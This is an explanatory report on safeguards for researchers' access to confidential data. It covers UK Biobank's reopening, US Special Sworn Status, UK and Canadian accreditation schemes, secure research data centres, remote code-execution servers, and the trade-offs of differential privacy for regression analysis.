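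The government published its own guidance, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), on 2 July. It covers how government-funded holders of genomic data should decide on requests, how users should access the data, and what to consider in applications from abroad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) summarises the main measures as secure environments, controls on international access, and protective security based on the Five Safes.

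The Five Safes framework sets no minimum standard, so adopting it guarantees little by itself. UK Biobank had used it to describe its old arrangements, counting a contract with security terms as its "safe setting" and a review of researchers' publications as its "safe outputs".

UK Biobank planned to reopen the platform in stages from September. In *UKB-RAP*, its chief executive, Collins (2026), announced that researchers would be unable to download results at first. Manual checks with limited capacity would start later in the year, and automated checks by early 2027. All projects would get six extra months. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* set three conditions: outside experts had to vouch for the platform's security, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each institution had to be up to date with its training, annual reports and deletions.

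The platform had not reopened by the end of September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins wrote on 22 October that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met the requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and the health-data bodies. New data are also on hold, and UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next release in the first half of 2027. The closure interrupted thousands of researchers' work for more than six months, whereas manual checking would have required 80 staff, which looked expensive before April. In late November, the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a session on 16 December about the staged reopening and what they will be able to take off the platform.

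## Accreditation, oaths and penalties for researchers

A contract such as UK Biobank's mainly binds the institution that signs it, and the usual penalty for breaking it is loss of access. Several statistical offices have more control over outside researchers, because the law makes it a crime for the individual to disclose confidential records. The United States and Canada apply such laws to researchers by treating them as temporary staff. In Britain researchers remain outsiders but need accreditation from a public body, and Parliament has created a separate offence that covers them.

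### Special Sworn Status in the United States

Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the Census Bureau, allows only sworn officers and employees to examine individual returns. It also lets the Bureau use temporary staff if they swear to observe the same confidentiality rules. A university economist who wants to study the records therefore has to join the temporary staff, with what the Bureau calls Special Sworn Status.

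The U.S. Census Bureau reviews the project first. According to its *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, at least two subject experts read each proposal, while other staff check it against policy, assess the disclosure risk and confirm that the data are available. The review takes up to twelve weeks. The project must have a statistical purpose, and the researcher must show that public data would not be enough. Projects that use tax records also need approval from the Internal Revenue Service, which supplies the records.

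The researcher applies for the status itself only after this. They send in paperwork, fingerprints and a notarised document, and complete online training. Next they fill in a background check on where they have lived, studied, worked and travelled. Finally, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency interviews them. The Bureau tells applicants to allow at least three to four months.

Researchers who pass swear to protect the data for life. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Oath of Non-Disclosure* covers disclosure "either during or after employment". Researchers must renew their status every year. *The Researcher Handbook* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) requires annual courses on data stewardship, census law, tax law and cybersecurity. Everyone takes the tax course, because anyone in the research centre might see tax information by accident.

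The status covers only the approved project and the datasets named in it. Looking up a neighbour's tax return out of curiosity is illegal, even if the researcher tells nobody. Revealing that a particular company appears in the data counts as a disclosure. Co-authors who both have the status may not discuss an uncleared result over lunch.

Researchers face the same penalties as Census Bureau employees: up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) notes that Title 13 sets the maximum fine at $5,000, and that a general federal law on fines may override that limit. The Bureau states the higher figure without this qualification. For tax information, the law also provides for civil damages.

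The Bureau also has milder penalties. If a researcher shows a colleague a result that the Bureau has not cleared but would have cleared if asked, it suspends the researcher's access for a first offence and sends a warning letter, with a copy to their supervisor. A second offence brings a one-year ban on new projects and a letter to the head of the university, and a third brings a lifetime ban. The Bureau may leave the supervisor out of a first case if the disclosure was accidental, especially if the researcher reported it, which gives researchers some reason to report their mistakes.

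If the disclosure broke confidentiality law, the Bureau suspends the researcher's status at once and may refer the case to the Justice Department. Two breaches within twelve months can also close the research centre, so the host university has its own reason to supervise the people who work there.

### The benefit requirement

Because Title 13 allows temporary staff only to assist the Bureau, researchers who use its data must do work that benefits it. Each proposal must offer at least one of thirteen kinds of benefit, such as improving the quality of a survey. Researchers then report every year on their progress towards these benefits. They must also produce a working paper and a technical report detailed enough for others to repeat the work. At the end, they certify what the Bureau gained, and the Bureau withholds the final results until they do.

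The U.S. Census Bureau tells researchers that nobody has a "right" to Special Sworn Status. It also requires every proposal to support the Bureau's ability to maintain public trust and credibility. A study showing that the census missed many poor households could pass this test because it would help improve the count, or fail it because it would embarrass the Bureau. The wording would allow the Bureau to refuse a critical study on this ground, though it may never have done so.

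### Accredited researchers in Britain

The *Digital Economy Act 2017* lets public authorities release de-identified information for research, except information they hold in connection with health services or adult social care. The research must be in the public interest. The main difference from the American test is that the research need not help the body that supplies the data.

The UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act* explains that the Authority accredits the researcher, the project and the "processor", the organisation that de-identifies the data and checks the outputs. Researchers take a training course and pass a test. ADR UK, a partnership that promotes research on government records, says the Act helps most when a project links data from several departments, because a single process then covers them all.

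The Authority must publish its accreditation criteria, the grounds for withdrawing accreditation, and registers of the people it has accredited. Green and Ritchie cite the Act as an example of principles-based law, which leaves the detail to accreditation so practice can change without new legislation. Accreditation does not entitle anyone to data. Under the Act, an authority "may" disclose information, so a department can refuse an accredited researcher with an accredited project.

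Anyone who discloses information that identifies a person or company commits an offence if they know they are breaking the Act or are reckless about it. The offence also covers people who received the information indirectly, so a student who obtained records through an accredited colleague could be guilty without having signed anything. By contrast, the main American and Canadian offences apply only to people who have taken the oath.

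The British offence has exceptions for whistleblowers and for journalism in the public interest. The rules for tax records from HM Revenue and Customs are stricter and don't include those exceptions. Prosecutors do not have to show knowledge or recklessness, and the accused must prove that they reasonably believed the disclosure was lawful.

### Deemed employees in Canada and recognised institutions in the EU

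Canada's approach resembles the American one. Under the Government of Canada's *Statistics Act* (1985), people who perform special services under contract count as employees while they do the work. Statistics Canada's *Frequently asked questions* calls them "deemed employees". Statistics Canada's *Application process and guidelines* requires a credit check, fingerprints, an oath, a declaration of any conflict of interest and a signed agreement. The lead researcher must also give the agency a final product.

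The Statistics Canada oath never expires, but prosecutors must bring a charge within two years of the offence. The usual maximum penalty, set in the early 1970s, is six months in prison and a fine of 1,000 Canadian dollars. A five-year maximum applies only to information that could move the price of shares or goods. A form from Statistics Canada (2026) for universities whose students want access cites the five-year maximum, even though that penalty would not apply to most leaks of survey answers.

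Under a 2013 European Union regulation, researchers can apply for confidential microdata only if Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has recognised their university or institute as a research body. Eurostat considers the institution's research record, independence and data security. The institution signs a confidentiality undertaking, and each researcher on an approved project signs a declaration. Eurostat can end access, but criminal penalties depend on the laws of the member states.

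### What law adds to a contract

| Scheme | Who can commit the offence | What they must have disclosed | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Special Sworn Status | People who have taken the oath | Confidential census information | 5 years and $250,000 |
| UK accreditation (excluding tax records) | Researchers, and people who received the data through them | Information that identifies a person or company, knowingly or recklessly | 2 years and a fine |
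| Canadian deemed employment | People who have taken the oath | Information that identifies a person, business or organisation | 6 months and C$1,000; more for market-moving information |
| Contract alone | Nobody, unless another law applies | Not applicable | Loss of access; a claim for damages |

Breaking a contract is not in itself a crime. The data holder can ban the researcher or the institution and sue for its losses, but it would struggle to quantify them when the leaked records describe other people. But a contract can cover conduct that these offences leave out, such as deleting files late or not submitting a manuscript. The American and Canadian offices use both contracts and criminal offences, and their researchers sign project agreements as well as taking the oath.

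A statute, unlike a private contract, can also protect the data from the courts. In Canada, no court can order a sworn person to testify about information obtained under the Statistics Act. Title 13 keeps census returns out of legal proceedings unless the person or business concerned consents.

Penalties are hard to enforce against someone in another country, so the U.S. Census Bureau restricts where its researchers live and work. Applicants, including American citizens, must have lived in the United States or its territories for 36 of the past 60 months and belong to an American institution. Researchers may not work on a project from overseas, and anyone who works abroad for three months or more loses their researcher status until they return and reapply. They can move abroad once the project ends, which makes their lifelong oath much harder to enforce.

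Canada relies more on people and institutions that can answer for the researcher. Foreign researchers must name a Canadian citizen or permanent resident as co-investigator. Statistics Canada (2012) requires this person to pass the security check and take the oath as well, even if they only give advice. A foreign student's university must sign the form described above, promising to investigate any breach under its own rules on student misconduct. The university could still discipline a student who had gone home, even if a Canadian court could no longer reach them.

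### What is known about breaches

There seems to be no public count of how many researchers with Special Sworn Status have broken the rules or faced prosecution. The Census Bureau's handbook describes the procedure in detail but gives no figures. Statistics Canada's *Annual Report on the Privacy Act, 2024-2025* (2026) records seven privacy breaches across the whole agency, none serious enough to count as "material". Six affected ten people in total, and the seventh concerned an internal system for staff records. The report does not specify whether any involved outside researchers.

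The lack of known prosecutions is weak evidence that the threat of prison works. The Census Bureau handles lesser breaches by letter, so such breaches would leave no public trace. Its researchers have also passed background checks and mostly work in rooms from which they cannot remove data, so it is impossible to tell how much of their good behaviour comes from the oath. Criminal penalties mainly target deliberate or reckless leaks, but Desai and colleagues found that most breaches by academic users are mistakes, which training and the Bureau's milder sanctions probably do more to address.

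The penalties may matter as much to the public as to researchers. The U.S. Census Bureau tries to avoid even the appearance of disclosure, because people who think their answers will leak may stop giving them. A statistical office may find it easier to justify giving outside researchers access if it can say that disclosure is punishable by prison.

### Delay, exclusion and the single portal

These safeguards take time. In the United States the background check comes after the project is approved, so a new researcher can easily wait six months before seeing any data. Statistics Canada usually processes an application in six to eight weeks, but the security check comes afterwards.

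Researchers may also have to pay. American research centres charge for access at rates that vary by location and can change when a researcher moves to another university. Researchers who link their own records on individuals to the Census Bureau's can expect to pay at least $25,000 per dataset. In Canada, most researchers pay nothing, but CRDCN, the network of universities that hosts the research centres, warns that those from universities outside the network may face fees.

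The residence rule excludes most researchers who live abroad, including many who would be harmless, and the requirement to have an American institution excludes independent researchers. Both rules make it easier to check applicants' histories and to punish them if something goes wrong, but neither tests whether a person can be trusted with data. A data holder that adopts the same rules should expect to lose some good researchers.

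The United States has made it easier to apply for confidential data. A 2018 law on evidence-based policymaking called for a common application process, and researchers can now use one web portal to request data from any of 16 federal statistical agencies and units. According to the Congressional Research Service, approval is expected to take 12 to 24 weeks, depending partly on how many agencies' data a project needs. It can take longer if bodies outside the system, such as state governments, also have to agree.

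The portal standardises the application but not all the later steps. After approving a project, each agency separately collects the information it needs to meet its own security requirements. The Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* describes a 2026 consultation on how the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis collect this information, with comments due by 8 September. If a project combines data from several agencies, each must also review the results before release.

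## Secure research rooms at statistical agencies

A researcher with Special Sworn Status usually works in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a locked laboratory that the Census Bureau runs inside a university or a Federal Reserve Bank. Researchers there can study records that the Bureau cannot publish, such as a single company's sales or a worker's pay. Unlike users of UK Biobank's platform before April 2026, they cannot export unchecked files, which makes the work slower and less convenient.

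### A day in the room

The U.S. Census Bureau's handbook for researchers, revised in February 2026, requires them to swipe a badge to enter, even when they are following a colleague through the door. They may not let in anyone else, including cleaners, security guards and researchers who have forgotten their badges. These rules keep out intruders and leave a record of who was inside. Researchers also may not lend a badge or password. Security cameras and an on-site administrator make it harder to use a colleague's login, as two people reportedly did in the UK Biobank breach.

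The researcher works at a thin client, a terminal without a hard drive, so a stolen terminal would contain no records. According to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*, the data stay on servers in Bowie, Maryland, and the terminal only displays what the server sends and passes back keystrokes and mouse movements.

The terminals have no internet or email, and researchers may not bring in laptops, tablets or USB drives, so they cannot easily copy files out. They also cannot copy files in, so anyone who wants to add outside data must send the file to Census staff, who upload it only if the approved proposal covers it or the Bureau agrees to an addition. This makes it difficult to bring in a list of names and match it against the confidential records.

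Each project has its own folder on the server, which holds only the datasets approved for that project. Someone who works on two projects has to use two separate folders. This makes it harder to browse data out of curiosity or pursue a question that nobody approved. The Bureau also logs what users do. The log may not stop misuse as it happens, but researchers know that staff could trace any misuse to them.

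Researchers can still carry information out on paper or in memory. Handwritten notes must stay in the room, printouts carry a watermark, and researchers may not type uncleared results into an email from memory. Until staff have reviewed a result, a researcher may not tell outsiders even whether an effect was positive or negative. The rule also covers results that seem harmless, because the researcher may have overlooked a risk. The Bureau advises researchers to allow at least six weeks for a typical review.

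Phones are a weak point. The handbook lets researchers bring a phone in and play downloaded music on it, while the Bureau's website permits phones only for emergencies. Under either rule, someone could photograph the screen. The room is therefore much better at preventing the theft of a whole dataset than the theft of a few records. To prevent the smaller thefts, the Bureau depends on its cameras, its administrator and the threat of prison.

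### Hosts, fees and waiting times

The Census Bureau set up its Center for Economic Studies in 1982, but outsiders had to travel to its headquarters near Washington to use the data. The bureau began opening centres elsewhere in 1994. There were 31 by 2019, and its *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* listed 37 in February 2026.

Universities compete to host a centre, often as a consortium that shares the cost. They have to appoint a director, pay for the room and its running costs, and show that local researchers would use it. The National Science Foundation has usually contributed about $300,000 to start one. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) puts the running costs at up to $185,000 a year for each centre, excluding the space, and cites an estimate of more than $7 million for the whole network in 2021.

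Researchers from member institutions usually pay no access fee. Others usually pay $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Data Access Fees*. Agencies that supply data may also charge. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, for example, expected to charge about $7,700 for the first year of a project approved in fiscal 2027 and about $2,000 for each later year.

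Researchers first wait for their proposal to be reviewed. NCSES, the federal statistical agency that manages the shared application portal, reports in its *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) that reviews in 2025 took an average of 53 days for requests to one agency and 129 days for requests to several. Including the background check, a new researcher can expect to wait at least five to six months after submitting a proposal before first logging in, or at least seven to eight months if the project needs data from several agencies.

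Some researchers have waited much longer because agencies ran short of staff. In 2025, four of the 16 agencies on the portal paused reviews, postponed their application window or withdrew datasets. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access to all but six of its datasets and cancelled most projects that used the rest. The tax agency's statistics division could not bring in researchers whose projects it had approved in 2024. Researchers can therefore lose access to data for an approved project even if they have followed every rule.

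### Working from home

The Census Bureau began letting some researchers connect remotely in 2019 and expanded the scheme during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*, researchers must designate one workspace in their home, take a training course, show that they understand the rules and sign an agreement. If they move, they lose remote access until the Bureau approves the new workspace.

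| | In a centre | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Badge, alarm and sensors | One approved workspace |
| Supervision | Cameras, on-site administrator and activity logs | Activity logs, and a video inspection at least once a year |
| Computer | Terminal without a hard drive | Researcher's own computer, connected to the Bureau's virtual desktop |
| Other devices | A phone, with limits on its use | None |
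| Location of the data | Census servers | Census servers |

Researchers at home still can't download the data, so the main barrier to copying a whole dataset remains. However, no one supervises them continuously. A yearly video inspection can confirm that the room has a door, but it can't show who sees the screen during the rest of the year. In the terms of the Five Safes, the Bureau accepts a less secure setting because it has already vetted and trained the researcher.

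A project qualifies for remote access only if all of its datasets are eligible, and the agencies disagree about the risk. Most Census Bureau data are eligible, including much of what it holds from tax records, but as of April 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics did not allow remote work. Researchers new to the network must also start their first project in a centre, so remote access helps least the people who live too far away to have used one.

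### Britain and France

Felix Ritchie devised the Five Safes for a British laboratory that grew into the Secure Research Service of the Office for National Statistics (ONS). As in the United States, the data stay on central servers and staff check results before release. Accredited researchers can use a secure room or a SafePod, a small booth at a university with a controlled door, a camera and a single workstation. They can also connect remotely if their organisation has an agreement with the ONS. The agreement puts much of the responsibility on the employer, whereas the Census Bureau inspects each researcher's home workspace.

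The ONS later built a cloud platform, the Integrated Data Service, as the intended successor. It offers more computing power and datasets prepared for linking. The two services ran side by side while the ONS moved projects and data across. On the new platform, researchers must still be accredited, their projects approved and their outputs checked.

France's Secure Data Access Centre (CASD, from its French initials) supplies a terminal that researchers install at their own institution and unlock with a smart card and a fingerprint. The terminal connects to CASD's servers and cannot export data. Fingerprints prevent login sharing better than passwords do because they can't be sent to a colleague, but a registered researcher could still unlock the terminal and let someone else use it.

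### What researchers have found

Castro (2024), in *Unlocking New Insights through Restricted Microdata*, reports that the American network grew from 176 active projects in 2014 to 572 in 2023, with more than 1,200 active researchers. Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, searched the work of US-based economists from 1991 to 2019 and found 589 papers that used the confidential data. These were only 0.64 percent of the papers in their sample, but 75 percent of the 589 had been cited in policy documents, compared with 44 percent of the whole sample.

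Castro highlights a 2017 study of the gender pay gap by Claudia Goldin and three colleagues. They linked answers from the 2000 census to employers' quarterly pay records, which let them follow the same people from one firm to another. Among college graduates, women's earnings relative to men's fell by nearly 30 percent between the ages of 26 and 39. About 44 percent of this decline came from men moving disproportionately into better-paying firms, industries and positions, and the rest arose within firms. Public surveys couldn't have produced this breakdown because they don't identify employers or follow workers for long enough.

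Another of Castro's examples is wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when people who lose their jobs accept lower-paid ones. In a 2024 paper, Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied a federal programme that offered this insurance to workers displaced by foreign trade, but only from age 50. They used confidential earnings records to compare workers just above and just below the cutoff. Those who qualified were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the long run. The comparison requires precise ages and years of earnings for many workers from affected firms, and a public survey would include very few such workers near their fiftieth birthday.

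Researchers who get access may already be more able or better funded, so their striking papers don't prove that access made the difference. Nagaraj and Tranchero therefore used the gradual opening of the centres as a natural experiment. They compared empirical economists whose university gained a centre with similar economists elsewhere, before and after it opened. Use of the confidential data more than doubled, and publications in leading journals rose by about 18 percent.

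The study found no sign that the gains had begun before the centres opened, which would have made the comparison misleading. The centres' locations also depended partly on the National Science Foundation's aim of spreading them around the country. Stanford had to wait until 2010 because Berkeley already had one nearby. Part of the increase came from economists who never used the data but took up topics and methods from colleagues who did.

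The study roughly estimates that spending $100,000 on a centre shared by a mid-sized consortium yields about three extra papers in top journals, compared with about half a paper for the same sum in research grants. The estimate excludes the researchers' own time and any harm from a breach.

### Distance, money and replication

The same study found that use of the data falls by more than half at 50 miles from a centre. An administrator told Nagaraj and colleagues that an hour's commute is enough to deter someone from applying. Well-funded economists can avoid the commute by hiring an assistant, who obtains Special Sworn Status and does the work in the room. Most users more than five miles from a host university have outside funding.

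*Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* (Castro, 2024) counts 78 universities with the highest level of research activity among the network's 125 consortium members. Nagaraj and colleagues found that 59 percent of papers using the network's data had an author who had already published in one of the five most prestigious economics journals, compared with 38 percent of other papers. The difference remained after they adjusted for seniority and field, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the access rules from differences in who chooses to apply.

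Remote desktops are the obvious remedy for distance, and prospective users want them. In a survey that Castro describes, academics rated online access 4.9 out of 5 for usefulness and in-person access 3.3. Finding information about the centres is another obstacle, since only 37 percent said they could do so easily. Remote users must also belong to a partner institution or make another arrangement, such as paying for a seat, so remote access leaves the problem of money largely unsolved.

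Replication is difficult because authors can't post their data for others to check. The Census Bureau keeps each project's files online for two years and then archives them on tape. Authors can publish their code after a review, which takes several weeks for the large packages that journals require. They can also share it through an internal library with people who already have access to the system. An outsider who suspects an error can read the published code, but needs an approved project and Special Sworn Status to run it on the real records.

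Authors can reopen a project when a journal's referees ask for more work. They can do this twice per project, for up to a year each time, at no extra charge. They have to submit the referees' comments and explain how the new work will benefit the Bureau, and they may not use new data or samples. These rules allow an extra robustness check, but repeating the analysis on another dataset may require a new proposal.

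### More demand in 2026

Demand for the centres may soon grow because the public files are losing detail. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the Census Bureau from adding random noise to its published statistics, so the Bureau must now protect people's privacy mainly by withholding figures or making them less detailed. In August the Bureau indefinitely delayed the latest one-year results of its American Community Survey.

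In *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) expect researchers to rely more on the centres, whose research papers the order doesn't cover. They also report concern about costs and bottlenecks for smaller institutions. Small and rural communities are likely to lose the most public detail, and many of the people who study them work far from a centre. The Bureau plans to expand the network's capacity, but more rooms won't shorten the wait unless the agencies also have enough staff to review proposals and check results.

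## Running researchers' code on data they cannot see

In a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, researchers can read confidential records but can't take them away. Some data holders don't let researchers see the records at all. Researchers send in a program, and the data holder runs it on the real data and returns only the results. Researchers don't have to travel to a locked room, and they can't photograph records on a screen. But they have to write their programs without knowing what the data look like.

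### From artificial data to a result

Suppose an economist wants to know whether a tax credit leads people on low incomes to save more for retirement. They download an artificial file that has the same columns as the real tax records but describes no real people. They write a program on their own computer, test it on this file until it works, and submit it. Software or staff check the program for commands that could display individual records. The data holder then runs it on the real data and blocks, rounds or blurs any results that might reveal private information about a person. The economist reads the results, usually finds something to change in the program, and submits a new version.

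Statisticians call this kind of system a validation server. Until September 2022, researchers could develop code on two artificial Census Bureau datasets, held on a server at Cornell University, and then have it run on the confidential originals. Mendonca, Miller and colleagues note in *Safe Data Technologies Validation Server Prototype* that agency staff reviewed the results by hand for one of the datasets, a database of businesses. Such checking takes a lot of work. Researchers often try several models before settling on one, and staff have to check them all because they can't tell in advance which one will matter, according to sdcTools' *Remote access issues*. Newer systems automate more of the work.

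### Four systems

LISSY is the job-submission system of LIS (formerly the Luxembourg Income Study), a data centre in Luxembourg that holds household surveys of income and wealth from many countries. Researchers submit programs written in one of four common statistical languages. According to LIS's *Job Submission*, results usually come back within minutes. Software checks each program before it runs and the output afterwards, looking for commands such as "print" and "list", which can display individual records, and for frequency tables of continuous variables. A table of exact incomes would have a separate line for almost every household, so it would amount to a copy of the data.

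LISSY holds suspicious jobs until a person reviews them. A programmer might still display records in a way the filter doesn't recognise, so LIS also forbids any attempt to view them and can end the access of anyone who tries. LIS provides small artificial samples for debugging and warns researchers not to draw conclusions from them.

OpenSAFELY runs code on family doctors' records in England. Researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners built it in 2020 to study COVID-19, and the records stay with the companies that supply the doctors' software. Researchers specify the variables they need, and the platform generates dummy data, which are random values in the right format. OpenSAFELY's *Safe data access* presents the design in terms of the Five Safes. The most unusual control is that researchers have to publish their code and a public log lists the jobs they run on real data.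 Patients can see what researchers have done with their records, and other scientists can see whether a team tried many analyses before reporting one. The log makes misuse harder to hide, though it doesn't prevent it. Staff still check results before release.

DataSHIELD, free software that dates from 2009, lets researchers analyze data held by several institutions that are not allowed to pool it, such as patient records at hospitals in different countries. The researcher's computer sends the same command to every site. Each site runs it on its own data and returns only a summary, which the researcher's computer combines with the others. For an average age, each hospital returns the sum of its patients' ages and the number of patients. For a regression, the sites return sums that the researcher's computer uses to update its estimate. It then sends the new estimate to the sites, and the process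 repeats until the estimate stops changing. Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *DataSHIELD*, report that in most cases the result is mathematically identical to one from pooled data.

DataSHIELD users can call only approved functions. None of them prints a record, and the regression function withholds residuals, the gaps between each person's actual and predicted values, because these could reveal individual data. By default, a site blocks any table with a cell representing fewer than three people and any regression with more than about one parameter for every three records. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* (2026) acknowledges that a malicious user might still reconstruct some records through a series of unusual calculations, but reports no known attack of this kind. Each site logs every session, so it could identify and bar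 such a user.

The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has built a prototype validation server for US tax data with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Few outsiders can use these data at present. *A Secure Query System to Improve Access to Individual Income Tax Data* (O'Hara, Straus and colleagues, 2026) reports that the IRS selected 25 of 114 research proposals in 2023. In the prototype described in *Building an Automated Validation Server Prototype* (Tyagi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), researchers submit a program in the statistical language R, and the server automatically adds random noise to the results. Each researcher has two limited "privacy budgets", one for results they look at while improving the program and another for results they publish. Asking for more results, or more accurate ones, uses up a budget faster.

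### How the noise works

Withholding results about small groups can't protect everyone, because two results that are harmless separately may reveal private information when combined. Suppose a town has 500 doctors, one of whom is the mayor. Someone could ask for the total income of all 500, and then for the total without the mayor. Both groups are large, but subtracting the second total from the first gives the mayor's income. A human checker might notice this, but probably not if two researchers made the requests a year apart.

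Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change a published result. Take two datasets, X and X′, that are identical except that one person's record is missing from one of them. A procedure M, which includes some randomness, satisfies differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S]

and the same holds with X and X′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) measures the privacy loss. At an epsilon of 0.5, one person's presence can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. At 1 the factor is 2.7, and at 5 it is 148, so a smaller epsilon gives more privacy.

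The amount of noise also depends on the question's sensitivity, which is the most that adding or removing one record could change the true answer. A count has a sensitivity of 1. The commonest method, the Laplace mechanism, adds a random number z from a distribution with density

(1/2b) × e^(−|z|/b), where b = sensitivity/ε

The number b is called the scale. One record changes the true answer by at most the sensitivity. Shifting the distribution by that amount changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the limit in the definition.

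The chance that the error exceeds t is e^(−t/b), so 95 percent of errors are smaller than about 3b. Suppose a researcher asks how many people in a county claimed a tax credit, with an epsilon of 0.5. The scale b is 1/0.5 = 2, so 95 percent of errors are smaller than about 6. An error of 6 hardly matters if the true count is 1,200, because it is only half a percent, but if the true count is 12, the researcher might see 6 or 18.

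Privacy losses add up, so the data holder sets a total budget. If a researcher divides a total epsilon of 1 equally among 20 questions, each gets 0.05. The noise scale rises to 20 and the error to about 60, which makes the count of 1,200 uncertain by 5 percent and the count of 12 almost useless. But the budget doesn't have to be divided if the questions are counts for 20 separate regions. Each person appears in only one region, so every count can use the full epsilon of 1, and the error is about 3.

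Averages are harder because a single person can have an enormous income. The data holder has to set a cap and treat anyone above it as earning exactly that amount. With a cap of $10 million and an epsilon of 1, the average income of 100,000 people would be accurate to within about $300, if the number of people is public. For 1,000 people, the error would be about $30,000. A lower cap would reduce the noise but also pull the average down by cutting off the highest incomes.

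### What happens to a regression

Economists mostly want regressions, which estimate how one thing varies with another while holding other factors constant. In *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (2021), Barrientos, Williams and colleagues tested whether differential privacy could replace manual review on a tax validation server. They used an IRS file of 172,415 altered tax records for 2012 and a public survey of 157,959 people from the mid-1990s. They ran each method 100 times at each of several values of epsilon between 0.01 and 20.

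Simple statistics stayed accurate. In a table counting people by income band, the running totals produced by the Laplace mechanism with an epsilon of 1 were typically off by at most 0.06 percent of everyone counted. The two better methods for income deciles typically had an average error of between $1,000 and $1,700.

Many published methods for regressions gave no measure of uncertainty, relied on assumptions that nobody could check, or lacked enough detail to program. Only one met the team's criteria unchanged, and the team adapted others to reach a total of six. All six add noise to the sums and products used to calculate the regression. Five differ in the distribution of the noise (Laplace, a spherical version of Laplace, two methods based on the normal distribution, and Wishart), and the sixth makes several noisy copies and compares them.

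The team then repeated a well-known regression of women's earnings on education. Without noise, each extra year of education was associated with 17.5 percent higher earnings. The best method used normally distributed noise and a slightly weaker privacy guarantee, which may fail with a probability of one in ten million. The middle 90 percent of its estimates fell between 12.0 and 23.5 percent with an epsilon of 1, and between 16.1 and 19.0 percent with an epsilon of 5.

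Researchers also need a confidence interval to judge how far to trust an estimate. The team calculated intervals in two ways, one of which ignored the added noise. They counted a run as matching the true result if the two had the same direction of effect, agreed on statistical significance, and had overlapping intervals.

| Effect on earnings | Epsilon | Interval ignores the noise | Interval allows for the noise |
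|---|---|---|---|
| Education (strong) | 1 | 24% match; normal width | 86% match; 15 times as wide |
| Education (strong) | 5 | 62% match; normal width | 93% match; 4 times as wide |
| Being non-white (near zero) | 1 | 19% match; normal width | 54% match; 4.5 times as wide |
| Being non-white (near zero) | 5 | 53% match; normal width | 82% match; 1.8 times as wide |

A researcher could therefore have an interval of normal width that was often misleading, or a more reliable one that was often too wide to be useful. Estimates for the model's three other variables were much worse, because their values were very skewed, which raised their sensitivity. Regressions on the tax file did worse than those on the survey. The team had also set each variable's limits from its true minimum and maximum, which a real user wouldn't know.

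Barrientos and colleagues conclude that a regression with usable confidence intervals needs an epsilon of at least 5. Experts disagree about whether that is too much. Early theorists thought an epsilon of 2 or 3 would release too much information, but the Census Bureau's 2020 redistricting data used the equivalent of about 17. Google's reports on people's movements during the pandemic used 2.64 a day, which came to 79 over a month. However, the Census Bureau's 17 covered the whole redistricting release, whereas a researcher would use 5 on a single regression and might want to run dozens.

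Economists don't seem willing to accept much noise in their results. In *The Case for Researching Applied Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, Bowen, Snoke and colleagues describe their survey of more than 1,000 members of the American Economic Association. Respondents said they would rather give up access to the data than work with results whose errors were too large. The survey relied on volunteers and hypothetical cases, so it is only a rough guide to what economists would do. In later simulations, the team found that noisy regressions generally performed well only when the effect was strong and the data met all the textbook assumptions. Modest changes to the limits set for a variable could make a large difference.

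The Urban Institute's prototype instead bases the noise on how much single records affect the answer in the data actually on the server. This needs less noise than planning for every conceivable dataset, so the prototype can handle more kinds of regression. But the amount of noise then depends on confidential records and could itself reveal something about them.

### Working without seeing the data

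Researchers usually begin by looking at their data. They plot it and check for records that make no sense, such as an age of 999 that means "unknown" or a firm that reported its sales in thousands. If they cannot see the data, their program may average the 999s with the real ages and return a believable wrong answer. Looking at the data also suggests new questions and shows which model suits it.

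Under differential privacy, each query of the data uses up some of a limited privacy budget. In *Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential Privacy*, Snoke, Bowen and colleagues (2023) ask what researchers should do if a journal's reviewer requests another test after the budget has run out. Control variables also add noise, even if nobody wants to know their effects. But a limited budget also discourages researchers from trying analyses until something looks significant.

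Error messages can leak information. If a program selects widowed dentists in one small town and the server returns an error saying the group is empty, the researcher learns that no such person is in the data. The server could hide the error by returning random noise, but researchers might mistake the noise for a finding. Mendonca and colleagues list error messages among the problems they still have to solve.

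One compromise is to let researchers see more than they may publish. The Urban Institute does this by giving researchers a separate budget for refining a program. IAB's *Data usage with JoSuA (Job Submission Application)* describes a German system for employment data with an "internal use" mode, where researchers can view automatically screened results on screen but may not download, copy or photograph them. This helps with debugging but depends on researchers following the rules. Panavas, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *But Can You Use It?*, accept that some exploration may have to happen without the full mathematical guarantee, and argue that the data holder should then state openly what it has released unprotected.

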